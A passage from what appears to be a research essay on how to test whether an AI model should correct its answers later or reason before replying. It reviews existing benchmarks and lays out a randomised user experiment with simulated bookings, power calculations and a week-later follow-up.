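| Self-Correction Bench | repair of wrong answers | right answers that a check could damage |
| Lachenmaier and colleagues' challenges | repair and damage after a user objects | reviews that the assistant starts itself |
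| MINT | first and last answers as medical evidence arrives | patients who act between turns |
| *Composition, Not Conversation* | when the right answer first appears | what the user does with it |
| *Clarification Is Not Correction* | acknowledgement and revision | whether the user notices either |
| *Simulstream* | final quality, lag and erasure | whether the withdrawn text was wrong |

Simulated users make many of these tests easy to run and repeat, and they are good enough for measuring repair and damage. But a simulated user reads every message, never leaves out of boredom, and acts only when the software tells it to. If it always waits for the last message, no correction can come too late, and the quick design will seem safer than it is. Researchers could program it to leave or act early, but they would first need to know how often real people do so.

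Blind votes come from real people, but the voters compare finished texts and don't face the consequences of their choice. They may prefer a confident wrong answer to a correct one that begins with a retraction. The compar:IA votes also showed that how fast a text appears can change how accurate people think it is. Votes are useful for choosing between two wordings of a correction, once the tester has checked that both give the right answer.

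### A full test

A full test would compare three versions of one model. The quick version gives its first answer and never reviews it. The revise-later version gives the same first answer, reviews it and sends a correction if the answer changes. The considered version writes and reviews the same first answer but shows only the result. If the second and third versions used different models or different amounts of reasoning, the tester couldn't tell whether a difference came from the timing or from the quality of the thinking. A developer whose product normally reasons without drafting an answer first could add that method as a fourth version.

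The software should assign people to versions at random and log every answer, correction and action with its time. The questions should come from real use, with the model's own mistakes at their natural rate, because models catch planted errors more easily than their own. The review has to run on every answer, including the right ones, which serve as a control by showing how often the assistant sends a false correction and how many people follow it.

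Participants should act on the answers, for example by booking a trip in a simulated shop, with a bonus that depends on the outcome. The tester can then create three versions of the task, in which changing the booking is free, carries a fee, or is impossible. The same question should appear in all three versions, with different people seeing each one. Otherwise the irreversible tasks might also have the hardest questions, and the tester couldn't separate the two effects. The version with no changes shows most clearly how much people lose when a correction comes late, and the version with free changes shows whether people bother to make them.

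People should also be free to close the chat as soon as they are satisfied, without losing pay. Many experiments keep participants until the last screen, which would guarantee that they see the correction. Once someone has left, the revise-later version should send the correction only in ways the real product can, such as a notification. The results have to include people who left, because they are the most likely to have missed the correction. They also have to include people who gave up on the considered version while it was thinking.

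Such a test would need about 3,900 decisions for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 84% and 81.6% in the invented example, and more if each person makes several decisions. The versions differ in what they finally recommend, or when they recommend it, on only 120 questions in 1,000, so it is more efficient to run the model first without human participants and find the questions on which the review changes the answer. The tester can then show people many of these questions and a smaller sample of the others, and weight the results to reflect how often each kind of question normally occurs.

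For the last part of the test, about a week later, the tester contacts everyone again, including those who left early. The first questions should require people to use the corrected fact, because asking "did you see the correction?" would remind them of it. For example, if the assistant first told someone that a museum opens on Mondays and later said that it doesn't, the tester could ask them to plan a visit for a friend. The tester can then ask what the person did after the first answer, whether they changed it and what they lost as a result. The tester can check actions in the simulated shop against the log, but has to rely on the person to report whether they passed the wrong opening hours on to someone else.
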